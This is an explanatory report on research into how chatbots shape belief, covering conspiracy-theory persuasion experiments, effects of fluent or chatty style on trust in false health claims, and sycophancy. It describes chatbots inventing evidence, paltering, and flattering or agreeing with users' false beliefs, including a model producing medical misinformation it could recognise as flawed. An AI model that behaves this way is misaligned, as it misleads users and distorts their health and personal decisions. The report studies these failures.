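Even when the chatbot argued for the theory, the effect was about 4 points smaller than without the instruction. Its failures to argue for the theory reduced the effect by about another 3 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to these failures, but by these figures the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. The split is approximate, because the chatbot probably failed most often to argue for the theories with the least evidence.

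Costello and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only conversations in which the chatbot argued for the theory or would have if asked. Promotion was still about 3 points weaker than debunking, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This is probably the study's clearest sign that truth helps to change minds, and it appeared only when the chatbot was not free to invent evidence for either side.

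The remaining 7.8 points show the limits of this safeguard. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive ones and leaving out the context, which is called paltering. For example, a health answer could list a medicine's real side effects without saying how rare they are, and someone who checked each sentence would find no errors.

A model's ordinary training can have a similar effect to the instruction. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2, like the other models, had permission to invent evidence, but it argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this kind of resistance was possible in early 2026 but far from standard.

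### Where the truth did better

Arguing for the truth more often produced large changes in belief, which the averages hide. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to mostly abandon it.

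Debunking also affected what people were willing to say in public more than promotion did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok and hardly changed with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

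Earlier work shows that a chatbot can correct even firm beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), US adults who believed a conspiracy theory exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo over about eight minutes. In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers questioned the first group again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant loss of the effect. In September 2026, they published corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The overall fall of about 20% and its persistence over two months still stand.

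We don't know whether false beliefs would last as long. Researchers corrected everyone straight away because it would be unethical to leave people believing a falsehood for two months.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why debunking works by removing parts of the chatbot conversation one at a time. Its two experiments included 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, the standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a chatbot that had to argue without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points. Telling people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no clear difference, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

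Halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not weaken the debunking either, which seems to conflict with the UK result. However, the shorter version still made about 18 claims per conversation, and the UK researchers cut their chatbot's replies to less than a fifth of their usual length. Perhaps a chatbot needs a reasonable number of relevant facts, and adding more helps less.

These experiments show that people respond to evidence, even about beliefs they hold firmly. The hopeful hypothesis also requires that people can tell real evidence from invented evidence, and the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories suggest that they often can't.

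### What people can detect on their own

People are best at rejecting a false answer when they are already confident of the right one. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which a chatbot disagreed with the participant about a reasoning question, choosing only those where the chatbot's past record could not explain the result. The chatbot persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. Most participants were US undergraduates, whose average age was about 21, and the rest were US adults, whose average age was 37.

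The gap between true and false arguments depended on how sure people were at the start. It was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the 17-point gap came from people who were both confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answer.

Confidence alone is not much protection against false claims. When participants in these experiments were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the figure would probably be lower for everyday knowledge.

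False claims seem to be less convincing than true ones when the chatbot has to argue for them. In one experiment, participants who were given only a bare statement of the supposed answer accepted false answers about as often as true ones. Participants accepted true answers more often only when the chatbot had to defend its position, perhaps because a conversation exposes the weak steps in a bad argument.

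But some of this advantage may come from the chatbot rather than the person. Chatbots gave up their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a right one. When Jones and colleagues left those conversations out, the overall advantage for the truth was small enough to be due to chance, although the link with confidence remained. As with GPT-5.2 and the conspiracy theories, people were partly protected because the chatbot was bad at defending falsehoods or unwilling to do it. A model that more reliably followed instructions to defend them would remove that protection.

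People also didn't learn from the errors they noticed. In the second experiment, participants who had talked to an always-wrong assistant reported more mistakes afterwards than those who had talked to an always-right one. But without feedback on their answers, they still followed its advice just as readily. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer on one question without concluding that the assistant was unreliable on the next.

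People who habitually thought carefully were harder to persuade, while how expert people rated themselves in the subject made no reliable difference. But that resistance applied to right and wrong answers together, so it may reflect general caution rather than skill at spotting errors.

True and false arguments worked about equally well when people were unsure of the answer, as someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom usually is. Jones and colleagues used questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, so their results can't show how well people detect wrong medical answers. None of the studies was designed to test minors. A younger person may have fewer correct beliefs to check an answer against, but we can't tell from these experiments how much that matters.

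## How does a fluent, conversational style affect belief?

A reader who doesn't know enough to check a chatbot's claims has to judge them by other cues, such as how easy the answer is to read, how long it is, how confident it sounds or how human the chatbot seems. In experiments with adults, longer and more confident explanations increased belief in an answer without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatty style increased trust in false health claims in an experiment with 477 people, but a much smaller experiment found no clear difference in trust between a friendly chatbot and a scientific-sounding one.

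### Judging an answer by its manner

People often mistake the ease of taking in information, called processing fluency, for a sign that the information is true. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions over several weeks. The students came to rate the statements repeated in every session as more likely to be true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found a similar effect without repetition in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. People were more likely to accept a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print contrasted clearly with the background.

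People have some reason to trust what sounds familiar or clear. A familiar statement is more likely to be true than a random one, and a clear explanation from a person can be a sign that they understand the subject. But a language model writes fluently about almost everything, including what it gets wrong, so fluency is a much poorer guide to whether a chatbot's answer is correct than a person's.

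People can also use length as a shortcut for judging a case. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. When the exam would come too late to affect them, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even if the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. People usually care about the answer to their own health question, which should make them read carefully, but careful reading only helps if they know enough to recognise a weak argument.

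The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a source by their beliefs about machines. These beliefs can be positive (machines are objective, accurate and secure) or negative (machines are rigid, unfeeling and incapable of human judgement). In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) asked 160 people to book a flight through an online agent. People were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human, especially if they already thought machines were trustworthy. A chatbot might therefore gain trust by seeming either more or less like a machine, depending on which belief its style brings to mind.

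### Do longer explanations help people judge?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length and confident wording of a model's explanation affect people's belief in its answer. They recruited 301 people in the US, aged 18 to 79, with a median age of 34. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

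The researchers asked the model for an explanation only after it had chosen its answer and they had recorded the probability it gave that answer internally. A longer explanation therefore couldn't make the answer more accurate, even if it made readers more confident in it.

The study uses two measures. Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. To calculate it, the researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band and take a weighted average:

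calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share right|)

The other measure, called AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Here is an invented reader who rates 100 answers:

| Reader's confidence | Answers | Right answers | Gap |
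|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 points |
| 60% | 50 | 25 (50%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points, and the AUC is about 0.55 if ties count as half. If this reader became more sceptical and lowered every rating by 20 points, the calibration error would fall to 10 points. The AUC would stay at 0.55, because the reader would be no better at picking out the wrong answers.

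The real participants weren't much better than the invented one at telling right answers from wrong ones after reading the explanations. The models' internal probabilities were a far better guide to which answers were right than the participants' judgments.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal probability | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
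| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between people's calibration error and the model's own. People had the larger error with all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second round, the researchers varied the explanations. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in the answer when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

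Processing fluency alone would make short explanations more convincing than long ones, since they are usually easier to read. Long explanations more likely persuade because people treat length as a sign of knowledge or give credit for each extra reason. This may partly explain why the long chatbot replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments were so persuasive.

The participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time on those questions. The researchers had picked questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Current chatbots would do much better on these questions, but that alone wouldn't make readers better at spotting the remaining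 mistakes.

People responded sensibly to "I am not sure", which suggests that matching a chatbot's wording to its internal confidence could help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Both calibration and discrimination improved. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because someone can know an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. With a health question, doubt could still be useful if it led the person to ask a doctor.

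Ordinary chatbots don't offer such reliable signals. Hedging was only a weak sign of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so a reader who relied on their confidence would be misled most on hard questions.

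### A chatty health assistant

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false health information. Its 477 participants were US adults aged 18 to 77, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an account of the experiment in the Russian newspaper Век. The researchers told participants they were testing a new health assistant based on ChatGPT, but the assistant, called Aida, followed a script.

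In a study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help* (McVerry, 2026), participants found a chatbot's information more credible when the chatbot, Aida, had a more conversational style. Each participant picked one question from a set of samples, and Aida's reply included false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Unlike the plainer version, the conversational one greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

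A credibility rating can rise and still be low, so the increase doesn't mean they believed that ginger beats chemotherapy. Aida also gave false information in every version, so the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The style may have raised trust in whatever the assistant said, which would be useful if the assistant were accurate.

Liao and Sundar explain the effect by the negative side of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The chatty style weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted Aida more. The style did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective, so people apparently came to trust the chatbot more without thinking that it knew more.

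A style can affect trust directly, through a change in some other belief, or both ways:

total effect = direct effect + effect through the heuristic

To estimate how much a conversational style raises trust by weakening the stereotype that machines are cold and mechanical, multiply the change in the stereotype by the change in trust that goes with each point of it. As an invented example, if a chatty style lowered people's rating of Aida as cold and mechanical by half a point, and each point lower went with 0.4 points more trust, this indirect effect would add 0.2 points of trust. The journal abstract describes this indirect effect and doesn't claim a separate direct one, so the finding is best read as the style raising trust by weakening the stereotype.

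The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the style, but they couldn't randomly assign how cold people thought Aida was. Someone who liked Aida for another reason might have rated it as both warmer and more trustworthy. In an earlier version of the work, a conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the extra trust to social presence, the feeling that someone is there. Both explanations could be true, since a person who feels that they have company is unlikely to be thinking about a cold machine, but it isn't clear which matters more.

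The script ensured that everyone saw comparable information, which a live chatbot could not have guaranteed, but it also made the conversation artificial. The false claims stayed on screen for only about eight seconds, by Век's account, and people asked sample questions rather than their own. Sundar told McVerry that real chatbot answers seem tailored because they address a person's exact question. A live conversation might therefore build more trust than the script did, although people would also have more time to think and could ask where a claim came from.

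### Did checking help?

The same experiment tested whether a way of checking the information would reduce trust in it. Liao and Sundar randomly gave each participant one of four arrangements:

- no way to check
- a cue, but no actual check
- a compulsory check, with a button they had to click before going on
- an optional check, which they could skip.

McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while Век describes it as a "check this information" button that didn't work. Both agree that it had little effect. People who saw only the cue trusted the information about as much as those who had no way to check it.

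When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people used the button, and trust fell among those who did. These people may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory check, which was randomly assigned, gives stronger evidence.

The chatty style seems to have weakened the belief that machines are cold, while checking seems to have weakened the belief that they are accurate and objective. That may explain why a check could reduce trust in a friendly chatbot without making it seem any less friendly. Every check in this experiment concerned a false answer, so the results don't show whether checking a true answer would restore trust or just make people more suspicious of everything.

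Fewer people may check chatbot answers in everyday life. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked what they read and 30 followed the advice. The survey is small, but a lower rate of checking is plausible because a separate search takes more effort than using a button beside the answer.

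Careless checking can also backfire. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, 15 participants judged a chatbot's answers with and without search results. With search results, they recognised more of the right answers but also accepted slightly more wrong ones (an average of 1.47 per person, up from 1.00), though this increase could be due to chance. They also spent about twice as long on each answer (82 seconds, up from 39). Participants who looked more deeply into the sources judged better, while those who only glanced at them tended to accept wrong answers.

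### Friendly or scientific?

A formal manner might also make people less cautious, because it sounds like expertise. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) expected this effect in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*. Their experiment at Delft University of Technology had 57 adults from the EU and the UK, only four of them aged 18 to 24. Each person had a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health with either a friendly or a scientific chatbot.

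The friendly chatbot used emojis, jokes and informal language. The scientific one used statistics and technical terms and referred to experts. Both gave the same facts, and each made one false claim over three replies. Every reply linked to two pages with correct information. Afterwards, participants answered three true-or-false questions and received a small payment for each right answer.

Degachi and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbots in how often people agreed with them, how many questions people got right or how much people trusted them. A separate group of 70 people rated one chatbot's style as clearly friendlier and the other's as clearly more scientific, so the styles did come across differently. But the trial had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large difference in trust, of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.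 The questions were also an imprecise measure, because there was only one for each reply.

The result is compatible with Liao and Sundar's. Both Delft chatbots showed a typing animation, which Liao and Sundar treated as part of the conversational style and used only in their chatty version. The Delft study compared two tones of conversation, while Liao and Sundar compared a more conversational chatbot with a less conversational one. A chatbot that seems human in other ways may gain little from emojis and jokes.

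Two thirds of the Delft participants (38 of 57) opened no links, even though correct information was one click away. Some said they used chatbots to get everything in one place. One was satisfied that the chatbot had supplied sources but admitted to not having checked them, so a link can reassure people who never open it.

The friendly chatbot's users opened the source pages more often, but this finding is fragile. Participants made 3.6 visits on average, but the typical participant made none and four made more than 20. The researchers' statistical model assumes that the variance (a measure of spread) is about equal to the average among similar people. Across the whole sample, the variance was about 58, or 16 times the average, so a few very active people could have produced the apparent effect.

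The effect of style seemed to depend on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy clicked more links with the friendly chatbot, and people with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the low-literacy group may have found the scientific replies hard to follow and looked for help, while the high-literacy group may have taken the formal tone as a sign of authority. If so, making an answer easier to read could make some people less likely to check it. But the low-literacy group had only 17 people and the high-literacy group 22, divided between two chatbots, so this is a hypothesis for a larger experiment to test.

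### When seeming human makes no difference

Other experiments suggest that seeming human matters little when a chatbot offers substantial arguments. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that talking to a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether people thought it was a machine or a person. That fits Costello and colleagues' finding that debunking lost most of its effect when the chatbot had to argue without evidence or reasoning.

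AI labels don't seem to change how people judge a text much, though this may be because people overlook them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text hardly affected readers' ratings. Only about 42% of readers of the labelled text reported any mention of a source. Landrum et al. (2026) found that people still gave more credit to licensed clinicians than to AI, but suggested that the design of the message and the audience may matter more than the label.

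Style may matter most when people have little else to judge by, which would reconcile these results with Liao and Sundar's. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot answered people's own reasons with evidence over several messages. Aida's users had a few seconds to judge a claim about a subject they hadn't chosen. Many health questions probably fall between the two, because the person cares about the answer but can't easily judge the evidence. Testing this would require an experiment that varied both the chatbot's style and the strength of its evidence, preferably with teenagers as well as adults.

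## What happens when a chatbot agrees with its user?

The experiments on style changed only a chatbot's manner, but sycophancy also changes its claims, because a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user already seems to think. Batista and Griffiths give the example of a user asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree either way. In experiments, agreeable chatbots made adults more confident that they were right, and people preferred them to chatbots that disagreed. In separate tests without human users, models trained to sound warm made more mistakes, including medical ones.

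### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy probably comes partly from the way developers use people's preferences in post-training. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This formula, the logistic function, gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Anything raters tend to like raises the score, and that can include agreeing with the user.

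As an invented example, suppose a user has a mistaken idea about a medicine. Reply A agrees with the user and reply B politely corrects them. Raters spot the error in A 30% of the time, and then they always choose B. When they miss the error, they choose A 80% of the time because it is more pleasant to read. Overall, they prefer A in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A slightly higher:

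score of A − score of B = ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

A chatbot that merely copied the raters' preferences would choose A 56% of the time. But training aims for high scores, so it can go well beyond that. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(0.24 / β)

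If the model chose A, the wrong answer, 20% of the time before training (odds of 0.25) and β is 0.1, training raises the odds to about 2.8. The model then chooses A nearly three quarters of the time, even though none of the raters wanted a wrong answer and they rejected every error they noticed.

If the raters had spotted the error half the time, they would have preferred A in only 40% of comparisons, and the same training would have almost eliminated A. The tipping point in this example is spotting the error 37.5% of the time. Sycophancy should therefore be hardest to avoid on subjects that raters can't easily check, which probably include much of medicine.

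### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the other rewards that had limited sycophancy.

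*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites the withdrawal as a sign that the problem already affects real products. The researchers tested whether changing a chatbot's personality is enough to cause the problem, without rewarding the chatbot for pleasing people.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the warmer replies and compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers.

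The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the model and the test. After the warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.

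The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. The figures below are averages across the models and tests.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model | +5.2 points |
| Sadness | +11.9 points |
| A false belief | +11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | +12.1 points |

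A false belief could be as simple as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The original models also made more errors with these additions, so the table shows only the extra errors that warmth added. Someone who is upset about a symptom and has already guessed the cause would meet both of the last two conditions. The researchers' online summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models say this does not work, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response" and go along with the myth.

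Surprisingly, a model can become less accurate when it learns from replies that were rewritten without changing the facts. People tell white lies to friends, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction often go together in human writing, so a model that learns more of one also picks up the other.

A control experiment supports the idea that warmth caused the extra errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the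 problem.

Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The five models are also old, and companies use more elaborate training than this warmth training. The results show that warmth training can reduce accuracy, but they don't measure how many errors it causes in a current chatbot.

### When the user brings a false claim

Users also repeat things they have read, and a chatbot may accept a false claim because of how it is written. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. They tested models with false health claims from three sources: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold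 milk, and several models accepted this advice.

According to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the models accepted 46% of false claims written in formal clinical language but only about 9% of those written in the casual style of Reddit. Live Science reports that the test covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, whereas Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

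The difference may not be entirely due to style. Live Science describes the comparison as the same claims in two kinds of language, but the Reddit myths were common ones, so a model's training data probably included many debunkings of them, whereas an invented line in a hospital note would be new. Either way, a user who pastes in an official-looking document can't rely on a chatbot to find mistakes in it.

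HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* explains that the researchers also presented each claim once neutrally and ten times with a logical fallacy. Adding that a senior doctor endorsed the claim, or that everyone knows it works, made the models less likely to accept it. Sycophancy does not easily explain this, since a sycophantic model should agree more readily when the user pushes harder. The models seem to have learned to treat bad arguments as suspicious and hospital notes as trustworthy.

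A model may also go along with a claim that it could identify as false. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models sometimes produced medical misinformation on request even when they could recognise the flaw in the request. A high score on a medical exam therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot will correct a patient.

### Pressure over a longer conversation

The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven models in long conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, where they had presumably seen less training text.

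Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call reverberation. A user's final impression could therefore depend on when they stopped asking. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the easiest to persuade, but mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Four of the models corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

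A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a test in which three chatbots answered mathematical and medical questions and then faced objections. The researchers counted 58% of the interactions as sycophantic, but this includes cases where the user was right and the chatbot improved its answer. Objections with citations were the most likely to lead a chatbot to a wrong answer, which fits the results with hospital notes.

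Details saved from earlier conversations can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with its user or mirror their views, Penn State reports. The finding comes from a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks.

### How do the models of 2026 compare?

The main 2026 comparison ranks chatbots on their answers to questions about films and novels. In RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, researchers first asked about a scene that does not exist, such as a reference to Hitler in *Good Will Hunting*. Chatbots usually said correctly that there was no such scene, but many changed their answer and invented one when the user insisted.

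In May, one of the researchers wrote in Stuff (2026) that Claude had resisted best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researchers are only now extending their method to health claims, so the ranking may be different there. Companies have also released new models since May. Claude also did best against repeated false statements in the Arizona tests, although those used a much older version.

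These tests measure whether a chatbot sticks to a fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of agreement, which they call social sycophancy, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A chatbot can contradict what someone says and still flatter them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to a user who writes "I think I did something wrong".

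The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of prompts about people's behaviour. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the figures for the three sets were 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49. The 51 comes from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, so the human approval rate was 0%, while the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

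### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on 2,405 people in the US, whose average age was 38. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

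| Experiment | People | Effect of agreement on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. This may be because people know more about their own conflicts than about an imaginary one, so a chatbot's opinion counts for less. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

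Participants rated the agreeable replies as 9% to 15% better. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness to return after one conversation, and the researchers did not track participants' later use.

A warm tone made no clear difference to how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Labelling the reply as AI didn't weaken its influence either, although people trusted it less. People who saw their adviser as more objective were affected more, and many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "honest". This resembles the positive side of the machine heuristic.

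The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved. They did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from approval making people more certain and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves.

### More extreme and more certain

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did include a control group in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the US talked to GPT-4o about gun control. The chatbot had instructions to validate their view, to challenge it, or no special instructions. The control group talked to it about cats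 and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and also used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

According to Iyer, the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme than in the control group and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but each came from one short conversation.

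GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so an ordinary chatbot may not have the same effect as one told to agree, at least on politics.

People generally chose the agreeable chatbot when they could. They also saw it as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased, although both took sides. After talking to the agreeable one, they rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

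The third experiment separated facts from validation. When the chatbots gave facts, the agreeable one made attitudes more extreme than the challenging one did. Without facts, the two did not differ in this effect. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the evidence that factual claims account for much of chatbots' persuasiveness, though the agreeable chatbot's facts all supported what the user already thought.

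### Why agreement can mislead a careful person

United Nations University describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become convinced of something false. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, the user grows more confident and suggests a bolder version, and the cycle repeats.

An invented example shows part of the problem. Someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a food is causing their headaches and asks a chatbot, which agrees. They assume the chatbot agrees with 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones, so they multiply the odds by 80/20 = 4, which raises their estimate to 63%. Their reasoning is correct, but their assumption about the chatbot may be wrong. If it actually agrees with 90% of true ideas and 60% of false ones, they should multiply the odds by only 90/60 = 1.5, which raises the estimate to 39%.

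*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, from the University of Florida, describes a study in which participants often found an AI more authentic when it shifted its opinion towards theirs in a neutral tone. This kind of agreement is harder to notice than flattery, which might at least warn people that something is wrong.

Not every experiment finds that sycophancy entrenches people's views. Human Progress quotes the abstract of one with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, mostly from economics and the social sciences. The AI measurably favoured arguments for whatever people were already inclined to choose, yet on average its advice moved them away from their first choice. One possible reason is that even a slanted answer mentions some points the person hadn't considered, unlike one that only validates them.

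### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Making chatbots colder could have drawbacks. Correct advice doesn't help if the user ignores it, and people may not tell an unfriendly chatbot what is really worrying them. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. After a cold reply, some of them could end the conversation before saying what is wrong.

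The evidence that warmth helps is mostly indirect. People trusted agreeable chatbots more and wanted to use them again, and participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought the challenging chatbot was biased. But these results are about agreement, not a kind tone. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy hope to find out how much sycophancy helps people use AI without discouraging them from checking it. They are also concerned about people relying too little on good advice.

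The experiment with warm and neutral replies tests the objection most directly, but only partly supports it. A warm tone did not make people clearly more willing to accept that they had been in the wrong, but it didn't make them less willing either, so a chatbot could probably be kind about bad news without weakening the message. Rathje and colleagues' results also suggest that a chatbot could keep some of the validation people enjoy if it gave them facts from both sides. That may not work for questions about someone's own behaviour, where the validation comes from the answer itself.

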